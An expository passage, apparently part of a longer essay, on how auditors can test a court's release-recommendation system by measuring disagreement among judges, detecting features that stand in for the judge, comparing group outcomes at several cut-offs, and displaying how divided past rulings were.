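Before a court adopts a system, its auditors should find out how much the judges in the training data disagreed. They can compare judges who were randomly assigned cases in the same court and period, and they can give several judges the same set of files, repeating a few later. Comparing ordinary caseloads can exaggerate disagreement or hide it. If two judges would each release 60% of defendants but have only 100 cases each, their release rates will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in twenty. Two judges with equal release rates may still disagree constantly about which defendants to release. Shared files fix both problems, but judges may decide differently when nobody's liberty is at stake. Neither comparison can detect a bias that all the judges share.

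The auditors should then look for features that stand in for the judge. One test is to train a second model to predict the judge from the facts of a case. Another is to take 1,000 real files, change only the postcode or the hearing date, and count how many recommendations change, much as Joe Collier changed two entries at St George's. The first test can raise a false alarm where one judge properly hears all the cases of a certain kind. The second changes one entry at a time, so it can miss cases where only a combination of court, charge and year identifies the judge. Deleting a proxy is not enough, because a cut-off may then impose one court's practice on another.

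Auditors should compare results for different groups both before and after applying the cut-off. Suppose every defendant in one group has a 55% predicted chance of release, while in another group half have 95% and half have 15%. Both groups average 55%, so comparing average probabilities would show no gap. With a 50% cut-off, however, the system would release everyone in the first group and only half of the second. Auditors should repeat the comparison at several cut-offs, since a court may later change the one it uses. They need a record of who belongs to each group, which many courts don't keep. The comparison also can't show whether a gap reflects bias or real differences between the cases, and results may be wrong for both groups even when they are equal.

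Finally, the system should show its users how divided past rulings were. A judge could see, for example, that 46 of 80 similar defendants were released, and whether most judges had released about half of them or some had released nearly all and others almost none. These figures should come from the record itself, because in the Strasbourg experiment a model's confidence was a poor guide to judges' votes. They should also leave out rulings made after the system came into use, which its advice may have influenced. Even then, the defendants are similar only in the recorded facts, a bias shared by every judge would look like agreement, and a busy judge may treat 46 out of 80 as an instruction to release.
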